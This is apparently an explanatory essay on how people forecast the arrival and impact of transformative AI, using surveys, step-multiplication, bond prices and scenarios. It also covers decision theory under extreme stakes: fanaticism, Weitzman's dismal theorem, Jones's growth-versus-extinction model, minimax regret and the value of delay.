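People who argue that the present is unusually important add that ordinary evidence can overcome a tiny starting probability. A given lottery number may have a one in ten million chance of winning, yet people rightly believe a newspaper that reports it won. However, newspapers rarely misprint lottery results, whereas people in many generations have sincerely believed that theirs was the decisive one. If one ordinary century in ten produces arguments as convincing as today's, those arguments can multiply the odds that this century is decisive by ten at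 most. That would raise a starting chance of 1 in 10,000 to only about 0.1 per cent, but a starting chance of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

MacAskill's argument bears on AI's rank mainly if the comparison includes the future. If the 24 earlier general-purpose technologies and AI came in random order of importance, the chance that AI is the most important so far would be 1 in 25. That is low, but a moderate amount of evidence could overcome it. Pichai's stronger claim also covers later inventions. If there were a thousand of those inventions, the starting chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

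### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters can also list the steps an outcome requires, estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier steps happen, and multiply those chances. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour.

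| Step | Chance, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Companies build enough chips and power stations | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too much delay | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause too much delay | 90% |
| War doesn't cause too much delay | 70% |
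| Pandemics don't cause too much delay | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't cause too much delay | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. The contest's judges had given figures from about 10 to about 45 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent, while ten at 95 per cent give 60 per cent. Few people can reliably tell an 80 per cent chance from a 95 per cent one on questions like these. The method also goes wrong if there are other routes to the same result, or if forecasters treat the steps as independent. For example, AI that learned faster than people could help design the robots, so success at one step would make the next more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for both problems, and they did assume that a world close to success would build chip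 factories much faster than today's world does.

Their figure for running costs now looks the most doubtful. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times cheaper to run in 15 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would make it a hundred times cheaper in less than three and a half years, though that estimate includes better software as well as better chips. But much of the low result comes from how much the question demands, since raising the probabilities of the first three steps to 95, 80 and 80 per cent still gives only 6 per cent overall.

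In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how many calculations a second the human brain performs, then projected when computers of that power would become affordable. She used a range of values for each quantity, so her result was a range of dates, with a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 20 per cent chance that it would come after 2100. Her median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands or more, and Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes in such assumptions can shift the forecast by decades.

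### Asking many people

Surveys show the range of many people's judgements instead of relying on one person's. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers. The median date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. But the median date for machines being able to do every *occupation* was 2116.

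An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap between the forecasts therefore seems to come from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues say the gap arose because the question about occupations also required businesses to adopt the machines, but the survey told people to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Their review defines the earlier milestone both as outperforming people at every task and as doing most professions as well as a typical person, though the second is much easier.

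Panels that answer repeatedly can at least test themselves on short-term questions. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of LEAP to predict the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best model at the time managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours, so most of the progress that the panel expected by December had already happened. This is some evidence that the panel is too cautious about 2040, but not proof, since it is one miss on one noisy measure.

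A median can also hide wide disagreement. When LEAP asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

Forecasting websites react faster than surveys. On Metaculus, which combines forecasts from anyone who submits one, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But the site can only score questions with a clear test for "yes", and such tests tend to be easier to meet than most people's idea of AGI.

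### Scenarios without probabilities

Some planners use scenarios instead of estimating how likely each future is. They choose the uncertainties that matter most, combine them into a few consistent stories, and ask what they would do in each. Convergence Analysis builds its scenarios around transformative AI rather than AGI because it is more interested in AI's effect on society than in what a system can do.

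Sarma and colleagues compare this with military planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. For AI, they describe three groups. One thinks larger versions of current systems will reach AGI by the early 2030s. Another thinks AGI will take new ideas and perhaps decades longer. The third thinks even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. They also suggest signs that should make planners abandon the slower scenarios, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August 2026 suggests that planners should already be watching for this sign, although it isn't the same measure.

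War games can show what people's plans depend on. In RAND's 2024 games, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

A vivid story can mislead because it feels likely. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, since more things have to come true. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), describes how AI might automate its own development within a few years. By the end of 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. A scenario without a probability also can't support the claim that AI will *likely* be the most important technology ever.

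### What bond prices imply

Anyone who lends money for thirty years is betting on the next thirty years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates should therefore reveal what investors expect of AI. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With fewer people willing to lend, interest rates rise in both cases. In the standard formula:

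real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven spending × growth rate)

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1 per cent and the dislike of uneven spending at 1. Growth of 2 per cent then implies a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies a real rate of 31 per cent. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 per cent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or bond prices were badly wrong, in which case investors who recognised the error could make a great deal of money.

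Share prices would be a worse guide. Good AI might raise profits, but it would also raise the interest rates that investors use to value future profits, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices.

Chow and colleagues found that in four rich countries, higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades. The evidence on extinction is indirect. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

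The rate of 31 per cent assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. If they instead saw a one in five chance of 30 per cent growth for the next thirty years, and 2 per cent growth otherwise, the 30-year rate would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points under the same assumptions, because savers care most about the futures in which they would still need the money. An even chance would add 2.3 points. Ageing populations and government borrowing can also move rates, so a one in five chance of explosive growth would be hard to detect. Bond prices are more informative about the near future. A one in five chance of ten years of such growth would add about 2 points to the 10-year rate, which fits Chow and colleagues' view that market prices are the clearest evidence against transformative AI when the horizon is within a decade.

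Other economists doubt that rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that richer people value an extra dollar less, but they might still value it highly if AI gave them much better things to buy. Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This could happen, for example, if the gains go to shareholders while buyers of safe bonds expect to be worse off. Chow and colleagues had already responded to worries about inequality by arguing that the rich have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30 per cent could hardly leave most people out. Their reply is weaker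 against Maresca's model because growth there reaches only 11 per cent.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If faster AI progress raised expected growth or the risk of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

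The standard theory implies that the average release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, by about 0.05 points a year, or a slightly lower chance of extinction or unlimited plenty. That seems an odd reaction to better AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including that AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer, but they can't tell from their data which is right. Investors seem to take AI seriously. But if economists can't agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates, a low rate is weak evidence that AI will change little. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that policymakers at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, are also debating the question.

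### Why the forecasts of 2026 differ

The dates people quote for advanced AI are often decades apart. The table sets some of them beside what would have to happen.

| Who | Median date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, 2026 | About 2028 to 2030 | AI can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | About 2033 | AI meets the website's criteria for AGI |
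| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply |

Kokotajlo and his AI Futures co-authors are forecasting something much narrower than AGI. Their "automated coder" only has to write software, and it could exist inside one company before anyone else had access to it. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a human professional, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the desk-based tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could therefore expect automated coders in 2029 and LEAP's AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

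The conditions differ as well. LEAP's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' medians put the conditional probability at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so it reaches 62.5 per cent around 2057. Removing the condition widens the gap between the LEAP and AI Futures forecasts.

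The researchers in the 2023 survey had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included regulation, war and other sources of delay in their estimate, and gave a 38 per cent chance of avoiding all of them. If they had left these out, as the survey largely did, their estimate would have been more than twice as high.

Some of the disagreement is real, and it is mostly about what happens after AI automates programming. The groups are fairly close on programming itself. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030, though replacing every programmer at a company would be harder. After that, AI Futures expects automated programmers to speed up AI research so much that AI soon surpasses people at nearly everything else. LEAP's medians imply a low chance of AGI by 2039,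 which makes sense only if most experts expect other abilities to lag behind programming by many years.

Even if experts agreed on when AGI would arrive, they would still disagree about how important AI is. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so two economists who both expected AGI in 2035 could still make very different forecasts of growth in 2050.

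### What forecasters can't yet check

Nobody has a track record at forecasting AGI, because no such forecast has yet come true. In their review, Sarma and colleagues consider this the field's basic weakness, and they rate specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as unreliable. They have more confidence in trends in computing power, in the scale of investment, and in the shift of most forecasts toward earlier dates. Language models wrote most of the review's text and its human authors checked it, so it is more useful as a summary of the field than as new evidence.

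Other weaknesses would be easier to fix. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests of AI often stop being useful within two years because models score close to the maximum, and that some models have probably seen the questions in training. Most influential forecasting models come from one person or a small team, and hardly anyone has tried to reproduce them. Companies also fund some of the tests used to judge them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this.

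Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because surveys, forecasting websites and computing models all show it. That reasoning would hold if the methods were independent, but the people who use them read the same news and often one another's forecasts, so they could all be making the same mistake.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling became a target that chip companies planned around, because each expected its rivals to meet it. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 leads investors to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on building it, AGI may arrive sooner than it would have without the forecast.

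## Deciding when the stakes are hard to bound

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI long before forecasters agree on what it will do. The usual method is to compare expected values. Suppose a precaution costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 50. It is worth taking if the loss is more than 4 per cent likely, since 4 per cent of 50 is 2. In general:

threshold probability = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

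If the loss is 5,000 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.04 per cent. People can argue sensibly about whether a risk is above or below 4 per cent, but for an unprecedented event hardly anyone can tell a risk of 0.04 per cent from 0.004 per cent. The answer then depends almost entirely on the size of the loss, so anyone who is free to choose that figure can justify any cost.

The same reasoning works for benefits. Someone who claims that AI could make the world ten thousand times richer needs only a small probability of that outcome to justify making an enormous investment or accepting an enormous danger. When nobody can bound the impact, people can therefore argue for racing ahead as easily as for stopping.

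Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) illustrates this weakness with a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

Pascal could reply that a liar can promise a quadrillion happy days as easily as a thousand, so larger promises deserve less belief. If the probability that the mugger will keep the promise falls at least as fast as the reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This reasoning is sensible for muggers, but nobody has shown that probabilities must always fall that fast.

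### The price of rejecting fanaticism

Philosophers call someone fanatical if they prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to a modest good that is certain, no matter how tiny the chance, as long as the enormous good is large enough. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Most people find choosing the research absurd. Wilkinson shares the intuition, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

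*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and hardly changes the odds. After 693 swaps, the chance of getting anything has fallen to a half. After 50,000, it is below 1 in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

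Someone who takes every swap is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical, while someone who refuses even one is timid, because they turn down a vastly larger reward to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

One way to be timid is to put a cap on how valuable anything can be. Suppose ten billion happy years is very close to the cap. One coin toss offers that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone who accepts the cap may have to choose the first, giving up a chance at a vastly longer life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery. A cap also makes the value of helping people today depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies, because the more good the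 universe already contains, the closer it is to the cap.

People could instead ignore any probability below a threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. But a chance just above the threshold would still justify giving up any certain good for a large enough reward, while a chance just below it would be ignored. The result also depends on how finely people divide up the possibilities. An AI catastrophe could happen in thousands of specific ways, each with a probability below the threshold, even if the total probability is well above it. Beckstead and Thomas fix this second problem by ignoring only the extreme ends of the distribution, but the sudden jump at the threshold remains.

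Wilkinson's strangest objection to rejecting fanaticism concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and so doesn't prefer some long shot to a safe option. They are also unsure how much good and bad happened in the Indus Valley four thousand years ago, which neither option can affect. Almost everyone accepts that a gamble is better if it gives a higher chance of reaching every level of value. If the person's uncertainty about the Indus Valley has a fat enough tail, adding it to both options makes the long shot better by this principle. Yet they know that if they found out what happened there, they would stop preferring the long shot, whatever the answer was.

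Recklessness also causes problems. One example is a gamble that pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Someone who went by expected value would therefore swap whatever they had just won for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either has a problem of this kind or breaks an even more basic rule. They also show that, on weak assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to the certainty of any finite reward.

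Christian Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that fully rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three modest principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. But to argue in favour of fanaticism he needs premises that are much more disputed, and even then he supports only a weak version of it. This debate is unlikely to be settled soon, so it is a poor basis for AI policy in either direction.

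Much of the debate about AI doesn't depend on accepting fanaticism. The LEAP experts gave Level 10 an 11 per cent chance by 2040, and one can take that chance seriously without being a fanatic. Fanaticism becomes relevant when someone asks how much a single donation or law would change that figure. If a donor has a one in a trillion chance of making the difference, the case for the donation may rest entirely on how many future lives the donor counts.

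### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected losses can become infinite even without a mugger making extreme claims. Martin Weitzman showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result a dismal theorem. It requires extreme outcomes to be fairly likely and the harm to grow without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.

A simple version uses a standard assumption in economics that harm is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ consumption, so each tenfold fall in consumption is about ten times as bad as the last. The table compares two sets of invented probabilities.

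| Consumption falls to | Harm | Chance (fatter tail) | Chance × harm | Chance (thinner tail) | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

Each row adds another 0.1 to the total with the fatter tail, so the total has no upper limit. With the thinner tail, it never exceeds about 0.11. Both sets of probabilities give the disaster in the first row the same chance, and they differ only for events so rare that nobody could check which set is right.

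Weitzman had a good reason to expect fat tails. People have to estimate both the most likely outcome and how widely outcomes vary from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread makes extremes more probable than a bell curve would suggest. We have even less relevant data about advanced AI than about the climate.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and that a fat tail alone isn't enough. Suppose each tenfold fall in consumption adds the same amount of harm, say 2.3, instead of multiplying it by ten. The fatter-tailed probabilities then contribute 0.023, 0.0046, 0.0007 and so on to the expected harm, which totals less than 0.03. Nordhaus also objected that people don't act as if zero consumption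 were infinitely bad, since they would then give up almost everything to remove a minute risk of a killer asteroid.

Weitzman had already accepted that putting a limit on the harm makes the answer finite, but he worried that the answer then depends mainly on where the limit is, which economists don't know. This worry seems right even if the infinity is an artefact of the model. Even if we take human extinction as the natural limit for AI, people who count only those now alive will put that limit far lower than people who count everyone who might otherwise have lived.

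Another problem with applying the theorem to AI is that someone could claim an infinite expected loss both for building it and for not building it. AI might kill everyone, but it might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Subtracting one infinity from the other doesn't give an answer, so the decision would still depend on ordinary evidence about which danger is larger.

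### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept for the enormous or even infinite output that some growth models allow. In his simplest model, each year of using a powerful AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as:

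yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. They consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The left side is then 6 per cent, which is less than 10 per cent, so the AI is worth using. As people get richer, they value another year of life more and another purchase less, so eventually they should stop using the AI.

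When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists write as γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
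| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

So people who agree on every fact about AI could disagree about whether to accept a one in three chance of extinction or only a one in fifty chance. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the left side of the inequality is 12 per cent, and society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones describes both yearly figures as completely made up, and nobody can currently tell which is closer to the truth.

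If well-being has an upper limit, assuming a more impressive AI does little to raise the extinction risk worth accepting. With γ at 2, today's well-being is 6 by Jones's numbers, on a scale that ends at 7, so infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. If the alternative were no growth at all, infinite consumption would be worth a one in seven risk of extinction. Since ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, Jones puts the acceptable risk at about 7 per cent. With γ at 3, it falls to 2.6 per cent. With γ at 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable, which Jones finds unappealing.

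Longer lives change the acceptable risk much more than money does. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent and halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way a second car does, and they can be weighed directly against the risk of dying.

Jones's model caps how well off one person can be, so no one can justify a gamble by promising infinite wealth, but it doesn't cap the number of people. When he gives the distant future more weight and lets AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90 per cent, because longer lives also mean an ever larger population. Many people would reject the model's way of adding up lives for this reason. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death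 of 10 per cent of people, and he notes that many people disagree.

The model is more persuasive about precautions, which can be worthwhile even if the possible loss isn't enormous. If people value their own survival at about $10 million each, as Jones assumes, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, or two and a half years' consumption. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), he compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Someone who thinks AI is at least that dangerous could support comparable spending on safety without counting any benefit to future generations, provided the spending would work.

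### Discounting weak estimates

Caps on value limit how much a huge reward can count. In the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky recommended doubting the estimate of the reward instead.

Suppose that a typical project does 1 unit of good for a given sum, and that projects vary by a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds of them do between 0.1 and 10 units. Someone estimates that a new project would do a million units, but the estimate is very rough, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. On a scale that counts orders of magnitude, a typical project is at 0 and the estimate is at 6. If both distributions are bell curves on that scale, Bayes' rule gives:

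adjusted estimate = 6 × 1² ÷ (1² + 3²) = 0.6

An order of magnitude of 0.6 means 10^0.6, or about 4. Under these assumptions, the project is therefore as likely to do less than 4 units of good as more. If the estimate had a standard deviation of only one order of magnitude, the median would be 1,000 units.

This also gives Pascal a reply to the mugger. Suppose the mugger promises a trillion units instead of a million, and his claim is now uncertain by six orders of magnitude instead of three. The adjusted figure falls from 4 to about 2, so he has weakened his case by promising more on weaker evidence.

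The figure of 4 is a median. The expected value is the average, which is about 43 because a small chance of a very large result pulls it up. The average was already about 14 before the estimate, so an estimate of a million units justifies roughly tripling it. Rough estimates should therefore change the expected value, but by far less than their size suggests.

Comparing many projects makes the problem worse. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser explains why the option with the highest estimate usually disappoints, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten projects are all worth nothing and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking project will seem to be worth about 1.5 on average, because it had the luckiest error. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) connects this effect with Karnofsky's argument,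 although Karnofsky didn't mention it directly. A funder who searches through hundreds of speculative causes for the one with the highest expected value is especially likely to pick one whose value was overestimated.

The main objection to Karnofsky's calculation is that the prior determines the answer. A bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude gives a project about a one in a billion chance of doing more than a million units of good, so rough evidence could almost never show that one did. Raising the standard deviation to two orders of magnitude would increase the adjusted figure from 4 to 70, and raising it to three would increase it to 1,000. A few projects, such as eradicating smallpox, have done vastly more good than a typical one, so a curve fitted to typical projects underestimates the chance of such extreme results.

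For AI, the prior depends on the choice of reference class, which the formula can't settle. Karnofsky didn't treat his argument as a reason to dismiss AI, as his later forecasts show. He also didn't expect people to run the formula, since according to *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, he thought the right adjustment was usually too hard to formalise. He advised preferring well-grounded estimates to shaky ones. For a funder, that means looking for better evidence before deciding whether a huge number is right.

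### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People who can't agree on probabilities might still agree on a policy. One way to find it is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. The table gives invented results for three policies on AI, with the regret in brackets.

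| Policy | AI has little effect | AI is very beneficial | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 5 (0) | 100 (0) | −100 (100) |
| Go slowly | 4 (1) | 80 (20) | −20 (20) |
| Halt | 0 (5) | 0 (100) | 0 (0) |

Racing ahead and halting could each lead to a regret of 100, while going slowly never leads to more than 20. The rule therefore favours going slowly, and it doesn't require estimates of how likely each future is.

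But the rule is just as easy to manipulate as expected value. If the losses in the dangerous future were ten times as large, going slowly could lead to a regret of 200, and the rule would favour a halt. Someone who wanted to race ahead could instead assume that the beneficial future is ten times better. Leaving out probabilities makes this worse, because a far-fetched future counts as much as a likely one once it is in the table. Minimax regret favours taking the precaution that costs 2 whenever the possible loss is above 4, even if the chance of that loss is one in a billion.

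Researchers at RAND developed a more careful approach called robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use computer models to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, then look for what the failures have in common. They change the policy, often by adding a signal that would trigger a different response, and test it again. RAND has used the method with water agencies in the American West, which have to plan for decades of unpredictable rainfall.

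This approach still requires judgement, but it can make the judgement easier. In the table above, going slowly stops being the choice with the smallest maximum regret once the dangerous future is more than five times as bad as assumed. Officials may find it easier to discuss whether the danger could be five times as bad than to agree on the probability of every future. They would also learn that the choice depends heavily on whether going slowly prevents four fifths of the damage, which researchers could study.

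But a water agency has decent models of rivers and reservoirs. Analysts testing policies on AI would need models of how AI affects research, war and employment, and the existing ones differ on nearly everything. Testing a policy in ten thousand futures provides little reassurance if the same mistaken model generated them all, and analysts can't test it against possibilities nobody has thought of. A policy that does tolerably well in every future may also do worse than a bolder one in the futures that are by far the most likely.

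### Buying time

When people expect to learn more, keeping their options open can be worth a great deal. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a new AI system is safe and would bring a benefit of 100, and a 30 per cent chance that it is dangerous and would cause harm of 200. Using it now has an expected value of 70 − 60, or 10. Waiting would reduce the benefit to 90. If people found out during the wait whether the system was safe, they would use it only if it was, and the expected value would be 70 per cent of 90, or 63.

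If they learned nothing, waiting would lower the expected value from 10 to 3. The value of a delay therefore depends on how people use the time. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if they have at least a 12 per cent chance of finding out. It also matters whether they could reverse a mistake. If they could switch off a dangerous system before it did much harm, using it might be the quickest way to learn.

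Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built these ideas into an economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises growth across many industries but might also cause a disaster, and people learn about that risk over time. An industry that has adopted the technology can't always go back. The best course is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the costs of a disaster.

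Their result is a clearer argument for caution about where people use AI than for a general pause. Gradual adoption produces evidence, since a few hospitals can discover an AI system's problems before thousands use it. The model is less helpful if the main danger comes from developing AI rather than using it, because a system that escapes from a laboratory could do harm before any industry has adopted it. Keyun Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that models of this kind, including Jones's, measure success by consumption or survival and so leave out much of what makes a life good.

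Results about pausing AI can also be fragile. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* used Jones's model to calculate how long to pause AI. In August 2025 its author added a correction because the original code had found answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause was optimal in some cases.

In 2026, people inside the AI industry began to call for more time. Employees of AI companies did so in a letter, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators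 whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models. If each company delays the systems it finds unsafe, systems that are ready don't have to wait. But this approach relies on companies to judge their own products while competing with one another, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model such companies move too fast.

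Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually halve the death rate, postponing it by a year could mean about 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, and counting every death equally, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counts future generations, or who expects AI to do little for health.

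Whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by that much depends on who takes part. If one company stops and the others continue, the world may get the same systems a few weeks later from developers who worry less about safety. If every company stops training but chip production continues, progress could be unusually fast when training resumes. A coordinated slowdown avoids the first problem, but is much harder to arrange and verify, and would favor whichever companies were ahead when it began.

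Independent evaluators inside AI companies are easier to justify than a long pause. They cost little compared with a year of lost progress, and their findings would be useful whether they supported slowing down or speeding up. The evaluators can therefore be justified without assuming an enormous potential loss, provided companies let them see what matters and publish what they find.

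## Overconfidence about transformative technology

Nearly every decision about AI depends on someone's probability estimates, and such estimates are often overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered fairly hard general-knowledge questions. When they said they were 90 per cent sure, they were right only 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

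Overconfidence means being more certain than one's accuracy justifies, so even a forecast about an extreme outcome can be well calibrated. Someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of reaching Level 10 on Silver's scale is well calibrated if about one in ten of the things they rate at 10 per cent come true. Certainty about AI's impact needs equally strong evidence whether the predicted impact is small or vast. The average LEAP expert gives only a 30 per cent chance that AI will matter less than electricity by 2040, so someone who is 99 per cent sure of it may be overconfident, even though their forecast sounds more sober.

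### How a score punishes certainty

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (stated probability − result)²

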